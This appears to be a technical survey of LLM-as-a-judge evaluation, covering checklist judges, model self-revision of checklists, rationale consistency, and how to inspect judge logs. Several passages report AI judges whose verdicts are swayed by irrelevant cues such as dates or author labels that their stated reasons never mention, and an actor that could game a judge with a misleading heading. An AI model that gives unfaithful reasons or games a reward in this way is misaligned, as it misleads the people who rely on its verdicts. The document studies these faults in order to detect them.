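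Adding checks need not make a judge reject more correct reports. When Asgari and colleagues increased the hand-written lists from two checks to six, the share of flawed reports caught rose from 52.1% to 100%, while the share of correct reports passed stayed at 95.8%. Without a checklist, when asked only whether a report was correct, Sonnet passed every correct report but also every report with a missing finding.

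The effect also appears with human labels. On RAGTruth, a set of answers that people had checked against source texts, a judge without a checklist passed 80.6% of faithful answers and caught 88.1% of unfaithful ones. With ten general checks, the pass rate for faithful answers fell to 41.2%, while the catch rate for unfaithful ones rose to only 95.0%. One of those checks forbade inferences beyond what the source directly supports, but answering a question from several passages requires some inference. On SummEdits, a set of summaries, ten checks lowered the pass rate for correct summaries by 14 points and raised the catch rate for incorrect ones by 8 points.

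A builder can relax the rule instead of rewriting the checks. Allowing one "no" raised the share of correct reports that passed the generated lists from 5.6% to 69.4%. But in a good checklist, a single check may be the only one that catches a serious fault. In the storage example, four of the five flawed reports that the hand-written list caught had only one "no", so all four would have passed under the relaxed rule.

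Accuracy can hide this because it depends heavily on the share of reports that should pass. The generated lists with 4 to 10 checks passed only 5.6% of correct reports but caught 98.6% of flawed ones, so they would score 52% for accuracy if half the reports were flawed, but 89% if nine in ten were. In the same test, the hand-written lists passed 97.2% of correct reports and caught 83.3% of flawed ones. The nearly useless generated lists therefore score higher once more than about 86% of the reports are flawed. The paper puts this point at 80%, but its published rates give 86%. Such proportions are plausible because people often build test sets by planting defects.

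### Credit and blame for each check

When a checklist fails good work, its owner can use the stored answers to find which checks are responsible, as long as a person has labeled each output pass or fail. The table shows which checks Sonnet answered "no" to on the nine storage reports, first with the hand-written list and then with the list Opus produced by reviewing the hand-written one four times.

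| Reports | "No" answers, hand-written list | "No" answers, after four reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct reports | None | 3, 6, 7 |
| One omits the logging problem | 6 | 3, 6, 7 |
| Two invent an exposure | 3 | 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| One puts the payroll files in the wrong account | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| One describes an attack the facts don't support | 5 | 3, 6, 7, 8 |
| One omits a weakness the list's author hadn't foreseen | None | 3, 6, 7 |

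When a report fails, Asgari and colleagues divide the credit or blame equally among the checks that returned "no". If n checks did, each receives 1/n, which counts as credit if the report was flawed and as blame if it was correct.

The equal split comes from the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result. If the checks are added to an empty list in random order, the first one with a "no" changes the verdict from pass to fail. When four checks answered "no", each has a one-in-four chance of coming first, so each gets a quarter of the responsibility for the failure. For most games, this calculation requires going through every combination of players, but here it only requires counting the checks that answered "no".

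Hand-written check 3 gets full credit for both invented exposures because no other check caught them, so deleting it would let both through. It also gets a quarter of the credit for the misplaced files, for a total of 2.25. After the reviews, checks 3, 6 and 7 each get a third of the blame for each of the three correct reports, for a total of 1 per check. Check 3 requires a recommendation, check 6 requires a mention of logging on the backup account, and check 7 requires a mention of deletion safeguards.

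If two checks catch the same flaw, each looks unnecessary, but deleting both means the flaw is missed, so the scores need to be recalculated after every change. A check may also score zero only because the labeled set has no example of the flaw it guards against.

A smaller problem is that hand-written check 4 requires a report to treat the harmless public folder as expected, but doesn't specify how to grade reports that don't mention the folder. Neither the report with the misplaced files nor the one with the unsupported attack mentions it, yet Sonnet answered "no" for the first and "yes" for the second.

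### When a model reviews its own checklist

In these experiments, having a model review the checklists for gaps and ambiguity made them much worse. Four rounds of review by Opus cut the share of correct reports that the hand-written lists passed from 97.2% to 5.6% in one run and 11.1% in another. Haiku's reviews also cut it to 5.6%, and Sonnet's cut it to 63.9%. All three models added requirements for recommendations.

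Review could also make a list too lenient. Asgari and colleagues had shown Opus 36 labeled reports, and Opus used them to revise the list, making recommendations optional and adding a check for any other real weakness in the system. That single revision raised the pass rate for correct reports from 5.6% to over 80%. The new completeness check also caught all 12 reports that omitted an unforeseen weakness; the hand-written lists had caught none of them. When Opus then reviewed the list without the labels, it called the completeness check vague and removed it for nearly every system. The list then caught only 25.0% of reports with such omissions in one run and 8.3% in another. Sonnet kept the check but turned it into a fixed list of expected items, with a similar effect.

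Across 12 sets of revisions, the models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only 2 had helped fail a correct report.

Opus's own tests didn't reveal the problem. Opus wrote 72 reports and the verdict each should receive, and the judge agreed with at least 71 of those verdicts in every round. The checklist still failed 94% of the reports that were actually correct, because Opus had included recommendations in its examples of good work.

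The drift also appeared on the sets with human labels. One round of review reduced the pass rate for faithful RAGTruth answers from 71.4% to 46.4%. Letting the model only delete or merge checks was safest. It did no harm on the cloud reports and little on RAGTruth, but on SummEdits the pass rate for correct summaries still fell from 78.4% to 70.6%.

Asgari and colleagues propose treating a revised checklist like a change to software, with rules for what to accept. They tried several such gates:

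- A regression test rejects a revision if results on labeled reports get noticeably worse. It accepted one revision that changed no labeled verdict but cut correct passes on other systems from 95.8% to 70.8%.
- A freeze protects checks that came from people or from labeled examples. New checks can still cause harm if they fail only a minority of reports.
- A credit rule blocks the deletion of any check with a unique catch and the addition of any check with blame. It failed to protect the completeness check, because each system had only one example of an unforeseen omission and the test withheld the label of the report it was scoring.

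Combining the freeze with the credit rule worked best, keeping 9 of 10 sets of revisions within 5 points of their starting quality. In the tenth, Sonnet had rewritten a frozen check so heavily that the software treated it as a new one. On SummEdits, the combination recovered only about half of the lost passes, because much of the information learned from the labels was in clauses within checks, and freezing whole checks protects those clauses poorly.

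### Poor scores, good rankings

A bad checklist can still allow a useful comparison between actors. *PanCanBench* (Zhao, Damle and colleagues, 2026) uses 282 questions that patients and caregivers sent to a pancreatic cancer helpline. Doctors training in oncology wrote 3,130 criteria for good answers, with some AI help in editing and merging them. GPT-5 then wrote its own criteria from the same guidelines and sample answers, and graded the answers of 22 models with each set.

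The generated criteria raised scores by an average of 17.9 points, but 18 of the 22 models moved by no more than one place in the ranking. If the only goal is to rank the models roughly, generated checklists may be good enough.

The scoring method helps explain why the result differs so much from the cloud reports. PanCanBench awards points for each criterion and averages them over many questions, so one bad criterion lowers an answer's score by a few points instead of failing it. If the generated criteria are easier for every model, all the scores rise and the ranking stays the same. The models' scores were also far apart, ranging from 46.5% to 82.3% on the doctors' criteria.

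The ranking was less stable at the top. o3 led on the doctors' criteria, but Grok-4 led on the generated ones with 95.2%, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher. A stable ranking also doesn't mean that individual answers received the right scores, which matters to anyone who uses an evaluator to approve single pieces of work. Zhao and colleagues conclude that generated criteria can't replace human ones, though they see promise in using them for rankings.

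### Better ways to generate checklists

For each new question, RubricRAG finds similar questions that already have human checklists and adds those checklists to the prompt as examples. In Dhole's test on medical questions, this reduced the share of physicians' checks that Qwen3-14B missed from 56.4% to 41.2%, and the unmatched share from 55.7% to 41.6%. But more of the checks repeated one another. The rank correlation between scores from the generated and human checklists rose from 0.43 to 0.55, so the two sets of scores still often ranked answers differently.

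The same study suggests that checklist similarity alone isn't a reliable way to choose a model. Training Qwen3-14B on human checklists made its own checklists much closer to them in wording, but the resulting scores tracked the human ones slightly less well than when the model was just given a few random examples.

Support Vector Rubrics learns from people's preferences and doesn't need human-written checklists. A model looks at pairs of answers and proposes checks that distinguish the preferred answer from the rejected one. The system learns which checks matter for which kinds of task, then adds checks for pairs it still gets wrong or nearly gets wrong. It builds a bank of about 1,000 checks and selects six for each new task. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 59.0% for self-written checklists and 83.1% for human-written ones.

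That nearly closes the gap, but the learned checks and the human checks still led to different outcomes on 26.8% of the pairs, and the human checks were clearly better on safety, at 92.5% to 83.8%. Much of the gain came from the learned weights. When Sun and colleagues gave the six selected checks equal weight, accuracy fell to 64.3%. The training data came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections behind RubricBench. The team removed overlapping text, but the system may still have learned the same annotators' preferences, so a builder with a different kind of task shouldn't expect the same gain. On three broader benchmarks, the system averaged 87.2%, almost the same as the 87.0% for GPT-OSS-120B with no checklist. Self-written checklists lowered that average to 78.5%.

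Rubricon needs neither human checklists nor preference labels. Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, have a model write five drafts for a task and test them on answers from a stronger and a weaker model. Each check gets a score:

edge = stronger model's pass rate − weaker model's pass rate

The system keeps the draft checklist with the highest average edge, adds checks for requirements the draft missed, and removes checks that the weaker model passes clearly more often or that an evasive answer could satisfy. The resulting scores aligned 9% more closely with scores from expert checklists than the best rival method's did. Training Qwen3.5-9B with these checklists also gave 4.5% better results on a medical benchmark than training it with the strongest alternative's checklists.

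The edge is a reliable guide only if the stronger model's extra habits are improvements. If stronger models more often add unrequested recommendations, a check that requires such recommendations would have a positive edge and could be kept, even though it fails correct work. Comparing the check's results with human labels on a few dozen outputs, like the 36 reports that Opus learned from, would reveal the mistake.

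## How to detect correct verdicts reached for wrong reasons

Because verdicts have few possible values, a judge model can often match a person's verdict for a different reason. It may rely on a feature that happens to accompany quality, such as neat formatting. Suppose the better answer is also the neater one in 85% of a builder's test pairs. A judge that always picks the neater answer will score 85%. If the builder then moves to tasks where the better answer is neater only half the time, the same judge will score about 50%.

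Using the verdicts as a training signal can cause this change by itself. An actor rewarded for neatness will learn to format everything neatly, and neatness will then no longer distinguish its good work from its bad work.

### The same winner for different reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user wants ads for a product called Tips. The ads should convey the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. Answer A offers four slogans with hashtags. Answer B offers three labeled options under a heading that says they are under 100 characters. The human expert chose B, as did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3.

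| Expert's reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |

o3-mini liked B's emoji and clear labels, and praised it for describing its ads as under 100 characters. It didn't check the length of either answer. An actor trained on verdicts like this could earn reward by putting the same heading above ads of any length.

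Wang and colleagues call this "deceptive alignment", by which they mean only right answers for wrong reasons. AI safety researchers normally use the term for a model that hides its real aims during training. Nothing in the example suggests that o3-mini was hiding anything.

### How to score the reasons

Rationale consistency is the share of human experts' reasons that the judge also gives. The human reasons come from HelpSteer3, a dataset in which experts compared two answers and explained their preferences. GPT-5 split these explanations into separate points, each about one specific fault, and dropped vague, repeated or contradictory remarks. The test has 1,000 comparisons, divided equally among general conversation, code, science and technical subjects, and multilingual tasks. Each comparison has three to seven human reasons, 4.4 on average.

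The judge lists its five most important reasons and then gives its verdict. Another model compares the two lists and scores each possible match from 0 to 1. A judge's reason can match only one human reason, which stops a broad complaint from collecting credit for several. For each item k, the method finds the set of matches π with the highest total score, and then averages over all N items:

Sₖ = max over π of Σ sᵢⱼ

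rationale consistency = (1/N) × Σ (Sₖ / |Rₖ|)

Here sᵢⱼ is the score for matching human reason i with judge reason j, and |Rₖ| is the number of human reasons for item k. The formula adds partial credit to the recall measure for checklists. In the advertisement example, o3-mini scores 0/4 and o3 scores 3/4.

Partial credit matters when a judge's output mentions a detail without explaining the problem. In a story-writing example, Gemini 2.0 Flash's output mentioned one answer's "Hinata dragon" but didn't explain that the story confusingly gave the dragon an existing character's name. It got 0.25 for that point and nothing for the other two, so its score was 8.3%.

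A judge limited to five reasons can score at most 5/7, or 71%, on an item with seven human reasons. The average score also includes items on which the judge chose the wrong winner, so a builder looking for correct verdicts reached for wrong reasons should calculate it separately for the items the judge got right.

### Similar accuracy, different reasons

Wang and colleagues tested 19 models, and even the best had a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its consistency was almost 50% lower. Gemini 3 Flash was likewise about as accurate as Gemini 3 Pro but much less consistent. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro had clearly higher consistency than Claude 3.5, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, although some of the weaker models had similar accuracy. All of these models are proprietary, so a builder can't assume that a proprietary judge has good reasons for its verdicts.

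The models ranked in a similar order on other material, a set of 207 creative-writing comparisons with reasons from different annotators. The rank correlation was 0.85, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved up to first place.

The choice of matching model also made little difference. Scores from Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1 were almost identical, with an R² of 0.983, where 1 would mean a perfect linear relationship. But that figure compares each model's average score, so errors on individual matches could cancel out. The two matchers could also share the same errors. The matching prompt favors low scores and gives vague criticisms no credit. The ranking of the models is therefore more informative than the 0.4 score.

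### Training a judge on its reasons

Wang and colleagues also trained Qwen3 models as judges, with this reward:

reward = score for the reasons × score for the verdict

The verdict scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so a judge gets no credit for good reasons when its verdict is wrong, and little credit for a right verdict when its reasons are poor. For comparison, the same models were also trained on verdicts alone. The table gives rationale consistency on both sets, and the share of reasons that praise one answer without comparing it with the other.

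| Training | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing | One-sided praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.1% | 23.9% | 17.8% |
| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% | 62.0% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% | 0.05% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse. It increasingly skipped checking the answers, because it could get nearly the same reward by relying on easier cues. Rewarding the reasons too reversed this, but scores improved by 12 points on HelpSteer3, the source of the training data, and by only 1.4 on creative writing. The model may have learned less about judging in general than about what HelpSteer3's annotators tend to mention.

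Still, Qwen3-30B-A3B's verdicts improved on other benchmarks when the training reward covered its reasons as well as its verdicts. It scored 82.0% on JudgeBench, compared with 75.7% after verdict-only training. On RM-Bench, which tests whether judges notice subtle errors despite differences in style, it scored 87.1%, compared with 84.9%.

Wang and colleagues then used each judge to train another model. The model trained by the judge with better reasons scored 69.1% on a creative-writing test, against 62.0% for the other. On a set of hard general prompts, the scores were 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The creative-writing result is direct evidence that a judge's reasons can matter for training even if its verdicts look good.

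### What matching reasons can miss

Experts can reach the same verdict for different valid reasons. In the advertisement example, the user didn't specify whether the limit of 100 meant characters or words. The expert assumed characters, but if it means words, A's ads are short enough and the complaint about length no longer applies. A judge that took the limit to mean words would lose credit even though its interpretation is defensible.

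Turning comments into a list can also discard sound reasons. In another example, a user claims that "Geoffrey Hurd" admitted that Margaret Thatcher had hypnotized him. One of the human evaluators pointed out that the man's first name was Douglas, but GPT-5 left this out of the list as extraneous. When GPT-5 judged the same answers, it brought up Douglas Hurd too, and got no credit for it. (It still scored 100%, because it found the three reasons that remained.)

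It is also unclear how many of one expert's reasons a second expert would give. A builder who collects reasons from several graders can measure this by holding one grader out and comparing that grader's reasons with the others', as with verdicts.

Recall also ignores bad reasons. A judge with three good reasons and two invented ones scores the same as a judge whose other two reasons are true but unimportant. The training reward is a little stricter because it uses average precision:

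AP = Σ (Pₖ × Iₖ) / |R|

Iₖ is 1 if the judge's kth reason matches a human one and 0 otherwise, and Pₖ is the share of the first k reasons that match. With four human reasons, a judge whose first three reasons match scores (1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.75. If the matches are in places 3, 4 and 5, the score is (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36. Bad reasons at the end of the list still don't lower the score, so someone should count the false ones separately.

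### Whether the stated reasons produced the verdict

A judge can also give the expert's reasons without having used them to reach its verdict. Wang and colleagues saw signs of this when they rewarded a model only for its reasons and it began to give verdicts that contradicted those reasons.

Researchers test whether a judge reached its verdict for the wrong reasons by adding an irrelevant cue, then checking whether it changes the verdict and whether the judge mentions it. *The Silent Judge* (2025) was an early paper on judges that rely on such cues without acknowledging them. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test of six judges on 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories. After each pair, the researchers added a sentence about each text, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then switched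 these descriptions and ran the judge again on the same texts.

The table shows how many percentage points the labels moved verdicts toward the text marked 2025, and how often the judge's explanation mentioned the date.

| Judge model | Weights | Shift, factual | Mentions, factual | Shift, stories | Mentions, stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Proprietary | 30 | 0% | 16 | 0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Proprietary | 13 | 0% | 9 | 1% |
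| Gemma 3 27B | Open | 37 | 46% | 31 | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | Open | 32 | 57% | 29 | 5% |
| Llama 70B | Open | 37 | 0% | 14 | 0% |

Claude 3 Haiku, the sixth judge, shifted by 71 points on the stories, and the date never appeared in its stated reasons. The paper describes the shift as the share of verdicts that changed, but the published values are net differences, so changes in opposite directions cancel out. The labels therefore caused GPT-4o to reverse at least 30 of its 100 factual verdicts, and the date was never among its stated reasons either.

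Judges can also mention a cue that has little effect. When the labels gave the authors' ethnicity, Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts, but the net shift was only 3 points. Education labels had much larger effects, moving the model's verdicts on the stories by 74 points, and it mentioned them 13% of the time.

Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that open-weight judges are somewhat more transparent than proprietary ones. Their evidence comes from Gemma and Qwen, mostly on factual questions, while Llama never mentioned the date. The prompt also asked for only a brief explanation, so some omissions are natural. The mention rates cover all verdicts, so readers can't tell from a rate such as 46% how often the judge mentioned the date when the date decided the verdict. All six models are old, so a builder should repeat the test on current candidates.

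Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tried to make judges less dependent on labels identifying a text's source. They gave five small open-weight judges pairs of summaries that said the same thing in different words. Misleading labels attributed the summaries to a language model or to older software, and the researchers then corrected the labels. When the judges gave their verdicts directly, 76% to 85% of verdicts changed after the correction. Asking the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency hardly helped.

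Making the judge collect its evidence first did help. The judge wrote notes with quotations for each criterion, then scored the summaries from those notes alone. Only 5% to 22% of verdicts then changed. With no labels, however, the judge using this method called 82% to 94% of the pairs ties. A tie is the right verdict for equivalent summaries, but a judge that nearly always calls ties will rarely change its verdict, so the test is little evidence of how the method handles pairs in which one answer is better. The study also gives no confidence intervals.

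Tapwal and colleagues report that the explanations changed by 0.75 to 0.81, on a scale from 0 to 1, even when the verdict stayed the same. This is hard to believe, because under their formula, (1 − cosine similarity)/2, a distance of 0.75 means a similarity of −0.5, which would be very strange for two explanations of the same pair of summaries.

A builder can test a stated reason more directly by changing the part of the answer it cites. If a judge fails "St. Petersburg" because of the abbreviation, it should pass "Saint Petersburg". A judge that fails the answer because it places the specimens in Moscow will fail both versions, even if its explanation cites the abbreviation. The test requires an edit that fixes only the cited fault, but it doesn't require a list of human reasons.

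### Whether written reasoning improves verdicts

Even if a model's written reasoning isn't a faithful account of how it decided, it may still lead to better verdicts. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, ran small Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off on RewardBench. These are the accuracy figures for the largest, with 4 billion parameters:

| Task | No reasoning | No reasoning, with a rubric | Reasoning |
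|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 95.1% | 93.2% | 96.1% |
| Difficult chat | 60.1% | 68.9% | 78.8% |
| Safety | 84.2% | 95.3% | 87.7% |
| Math and code | 77.1% | 78.5% | 96.1% |

Reasoning raised average accuracy by 10.5 points and used about 1.8 times the computation. On safety, a written rubric helped more than reasoning did, probably because those verdicts depend on a policy that the model can't infer. Even with reasoning, the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored 46.6% on difficult chat, below the 50% expected by chance.

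It also made verdicts more consistent, raising the average from about 85% to 91% in tests by Jayarao and colleagues. They planted cues such as a claim that 90% of people prefer one of the answers, swapped the order of the answers, and made the worse answer longer. They measured only the verdicts, so their results don't show whether a judge that still followed a cue mentioned it.

*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with Qwen3 models of up to 8 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Reasoning helped most with math and code, where a judge has to check individual steps. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions and sometimes made verdicts worse, in some cases because the model brought in irrelevant considerations. On the three datasets for which the paper gives a ratio, reasoning used 3.4 to 11.2 times as many tokens. This is a larger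 increase than Jayarao and colleagues' figure suggests, but they measured total computation rather than tokens.

Turning reasoning on may matter more than how much the model reasons. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent reasoning models check 600 answers to very hard exam questions against the correct answers. Average accuracy was 96.5% and differed by only 0.1 points between low and medium reasoning effort.

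This test couldn't have shown much of a difference, though. Vaugrante and Hagendorff ran 60 combinations of model, prompt and effort, and treated the majority verdict as correct wherever at least 90% of them agreed. All 60 agreed on 429 of the 600 answers, so they all counted as correct there by definition. On the 47 most disputed answers, for which people decided the correct verdict, changing the effort changed 13.5% of verdicts, but the gains and losses in accuracy nearly canceled out.

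Accuracy doesn't show whether a judge's errors are false passes or false fails. In the same study, on 124 answers with slight disagreement, every error by GPT-5.5 and the open-weight gpt-oss 120B was a false fail, while every error by Gemini 3.7 Flash was a false pass. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have favored the answers because Gemini 3.1 Pro, a model from the same family, wrote them.

Reading the actor's reasoning, as distinct from writing its own, can make a judge less accurate. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B passed 63.8% of answers when it saw only the answers, and 93.6% when it also saw the reasoning behind them. Its agreement with the correct labels fell from 54.6% to 41.2%. The published error rates imply that about 36% of the answers were right, and that the judge's specificity, the share of wrong answers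 it rejected, fell from 43% to 9%.

Human reasoning might be a better guide, but most sets of human verdicts come without it. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) use a language model to infer the missing reasoning. They generate several candidate explanations and discard those that don't fit the human verdict, a process called rejection sampling. They then train open-weight judges on the remaining explanations and use the same explanations to write clearer instructions for proprietary judges. Both methods improved agreement with people, and the clearer instructions also made different models agree more with one another.

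But checking that an explanation fits the verdict is a weak test. o3-mini's praise for emoji and labels fits the expert's choice of B, so this kind of filter could keep it. A builder who uses inferred explanations should ask graders to write their own reasons for at least a sample of verdicts, and compare those reasons with the inferred ones.

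## How to inspect judge logs

Bhonsle and colleagues noticed Qwen's weak checklists by reading judge logs, but they don't report how many logs they read, how they chose them or what they counted as a weak question. A builder can get a firmer answer by deciding all three before reading any logs.

### What to store

In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recommend that a log include the grader's input, rubric and decision as well as the actor's submission. If an evaluator has several steps, the log needs to record each one.

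| Record | What it helps a reader find out |
|---|---|
| Exact model, host, settings and date | Whether two runs used the same model |
| Full prompt for each step | Whether a fault came from the instructions |
| Raw output of each step | What the model wrote before any program processed it |
| Checklist before and after filtering | Whether the model or the filter left out a check |
| Evidence for each check, with its place in the actor's log | Whether the passage means what the judge model took it to mean |
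| Answer and reason for each check | Whether the answer follows from the evidence |
| Verdict and reason | How the evaluator weighed the answers |
| Parse errors, retries and fallback rules | Whether the model or a default setting produced an answer |

Evaluators often edit the checklist after the judge model writes it, as the filter in Bhonsle and colleagues' evaluator does, so both the original and edited versions matter. If the final list has no check for abbreviations, the judge model may never have written one, or the filter may have deleted it, and these problems need different fixes.

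A fallback rule determines what happens when a program can't read the model's output. Suppose the program accepts only "yes" or "no" and the model writes "Mostly yes". If the rule counts anything unreadable as "no", a model that often breaks the format will seem strict. On a test set where most work should fail, it will also seem accurate. This could explain some of Llama 3.2's ten fails on GAIA, but the paper doesn't report the number of parse errors, so readers can't check.

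A model's name doesn't always identify the exact version being used. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the hosting company Together AI switched its DeepSeek R1 service to a newer version on release day without changing the name. By default, OpenRouter, which passes requests on to various hosts, could use 4-bit weights for one call and 8-bit weights for the next. Both examples involve open-weight models, so builders can rely on fixed weights only if they run the model themselves or get the host to commit to a version.

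### How much of the model's work is visible

A builder who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can save all the text it generates, including any reasoning, along with the probability it gave each token. With a proprietary model, the builder can save only what the owner's service returns, which may be the full reasoning, a summary of it or just the answer, with or without token probabilities. An open-weight model on someone else's service has similar limits. Because what a service returns differs between models and can change, it makes sense to check each candidate's current documentation and save a sample response before committing to it.

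Token probabilities help a reader choose which logs to inspect. A "no" with a probability of 51% deserves a closer look than one with 99%. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest using these probabilities where they are available, and warn that the confidence a model states in words may be poorly calibrated.

Reasoning settings are also hard to compare. Kapoor and colleagues found that "high" effort meant 4,096 tokens for Anthropic's models in the software they used, while OpenAI didn't disclose what its levels meant.

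If one candidate's log has ten pages of reasoning and the other's has two sentences, readers will probably find more mistakes in the longer one, which can bias the comparison. A fair comparison uses only what both logs contain, normally the checklist, the evidence, the answers and the short reasons. Readers can then use the longer reasoning to look for the cause of a fault, though it may not faithfully describe how the model decided.

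### Which logs to read

All the candidates should grade the same items. With two candidates, the items then fall into four groups: both right, only the first right, only the second right, and both wrong. The difference in accuracy comes from the items that only one candidate got right, and there are usually few enough of these to read them all. But a judge can also reach a correct verdict in a faulty way, and most such cases are among the items both candidates got right, so the builder needs to read a random sample of those too.

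Dubois and colleagues also suggest reading runs whose scores vary between repeated attempts, cases that barely passed or failed, and extra examples of rare but important categories. These are good places to look for faults, but a builder shouldn't use them to estimate how common a fault is, because they aren't random samples.

How many clean logs should someone read before concluding that a fault is rare? If a share p of logs have the fault and a reader notices a share s of the faulty ones, the number needed for 95% confidence is

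n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p × s)

To rule out a fault rate of 5% or more, a reader who notices every fault must find none in 59 logs. The number of logs rises to 74 for a reader who notices 80% of faults and 119 for one who notices half. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) gives matching figures. For a rate of 2.5%, however, the paper gives 99 logs for the reader who notices every fault and 199 for the one who notices half. The same formula gives 119 and 239, and the published numbers fit a rate of 3%.

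### A coding sheet

Two people should read the logs separately and in random order, without knowing which model produced each one. Dubois and colleagues recommend that readers also not know what result the researcher expects. The readers judge the checklist first, from the task description alone, because someone who already knows that a verdict was wrong will easily see faults in the checklist. They then see the evidence, the answers and the verdict, and finally the reference answer.

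| Step | Code | Fault |
|---|---|---|
| Run | R | An unreadable output, a fallback answer or a missing record |
| Checklist | C1 | Omits a requirement of the task |
| Checklist | C2 | Adds a requirement the task doesn't have |
| Checklist | C3 | Tests something trivial, repeated or impossible to observe |
| Evidence | E1 | Misses a relevant passage that is in the actor's log |
| Evidence | E2 | Uses an irrelevant passage |
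| Evidence | E3 | Presents a plan or a claim as something the actor did |
| Answer | A1 | Contradicts the evidence |
| Answer | A2 | Depends on the actor's word or on a fact nobody checked |
| Verdict | V | Ignores an answer or gives it the wrong weight |

The readers also score each fault's severity on a scale adapted from the one Mohl and colleagues used for flaws in benchmarks. A fault scores 1 if it is debatable, 2 if it is clear but didn't change the verdict, and 3 if it is clear and did change the verdict. The readers then record only the first step with a fault scored 2 or 3, so that a bad check that also leads to useless evidence and a meaningless answer isn't counted three times.

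When the readers disagree, they should discuss the log and settle on a code, but report how often they agreed before the discussion. Even careful readers can differ a good deal. Kirgis and colleagues looked for faulty tasks in τ-Bench Airline, a customer service benchmark, and later learned that a team at Amazon had done the same. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks (a kappa of 0.64).

### The "St. Petersburg" log

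Bhonsle and colleagues print the full judge log for the specimen question, in which the evaluator failed "St. Petersburg" as an abbreviation. This looks pedantic, but it was correct by the terms of the task. The reference answer in GAIA is "Saint Petersburg", and the system prompt that Mialon and colleagues used forbids abbreviations, giving cities as its example. The full title of Nedoshivina's *A catalogue of type specimens of the Tortricidae* (2010) confirms that the actor had the right city, so the abbreviation was the answer's only fault.

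This verdict is correct, but the evidence for the check on whether the actor gave a city name doesn't show what the actor answered. The evidence consists of part of the actor's plan, which describes what it will do once it finds the paper, and the catalogue's title, which shows where the specimens are. The judge model could still answer correctly because the evaluator also gave it the actor's final answer.

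To check whether the actor identified the right city, the judge model had to supply ZISP's location itself. The retriever had already found the catalogue's title, which includes the city, but it did so for the other check.

On the coding sheet, the check for a city name gets a C3 with a severity of 1 because the check for the right city nearly covers it. The first clear fault is in the evidence, which gets an E3 for the plan and an E1 for the missing title, with a severity of 2. A builder who read only the logs of wrong verdicts would miss this fault.

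The printed log also omits the model's name, the prompts and the checks that the filter removed. It gives the verdict as "no" without a reason, so readers can't tell how the last module weighed two yeses against one no.

The paper's other printed log, for the heatmap task, shows how the evaluator decided each answer. It marks the checks on missing values, the heatmap and the returned results as "reasoning", which means a language model answered them by reading the code instead of using Magentic-One to run it. Running the code could have revealed a bug. The task asks the function to standardize only the numeric columns, but the function computes an average for every column, so it would crash on a table with a column of names.

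### Three faults from the same evaluator

The paper's error analysis describes three more faults, which belong to three different steps.

The evidence module sometimes takes passages from the actor's plan, as it did in the specimen log. In the more serious cases, the next module treats the plan as proof that the actor carried it out, and the evaluator reaches the wrong verdict. Storing each passage with its position and type (plan, action, tool result or final message) would make this easy to spot.

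The checklist module can treat events in a fictional scenario as instructions. In the role-playing task about a vampire hunt, the evaluator's checks tested whether the AI agent had traveled to the village and whether it had seen the vampire jumping from rooftop to rooftop. An agent that only writes text can't do either, so these checks get a C3. A useful check would test whether the response stays in character, or whether it covers the investigation that the task requested.

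The third fault is hard to find by reading the judge log alone. In one example, the actor had to identify which author of a 2015 paper on pie menus and linear menus had published before, and give the title of that author's first paper. The actor's answer was wrong, but the evaluator passed it because the evidence in the actor's log supported it. The judge log could look consistent throughout, so readers need the reference answer to discover the problem, which they would code as A2.

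Bhonsle and colleagues designed the evaluator not to solve tasks itself, to keep its role separate from the actor's. They conclude from this case that a judge must perform the task to validate an answer. That may be more than is necessary, since looking up the authors' publication lists would be enough for the pie menu question.

### A worked tally for two invented models

Birch and Cedar, and all the numbers in this example, are invented. Both models graded the same 150 items inside the same evaluator. Birch was right on 123 (82%) and Cedar on 117 (78%). Two readers then coded both models' logs for 75 of the items, including every item on which at least one model was wrong.

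| Verdicts | Items | Items read | Faulty checklists, Birch | Faulty checklists, Cedar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 105 | 30 | 9 | 3 |
| Only Birch right | 18 | 18 | 6 | 5 |
| Only Cedar right | 12 | 12 | 7 | 1 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 15 | 8 | 5 |
| Total | 150 | 75 | 30 | 14 |

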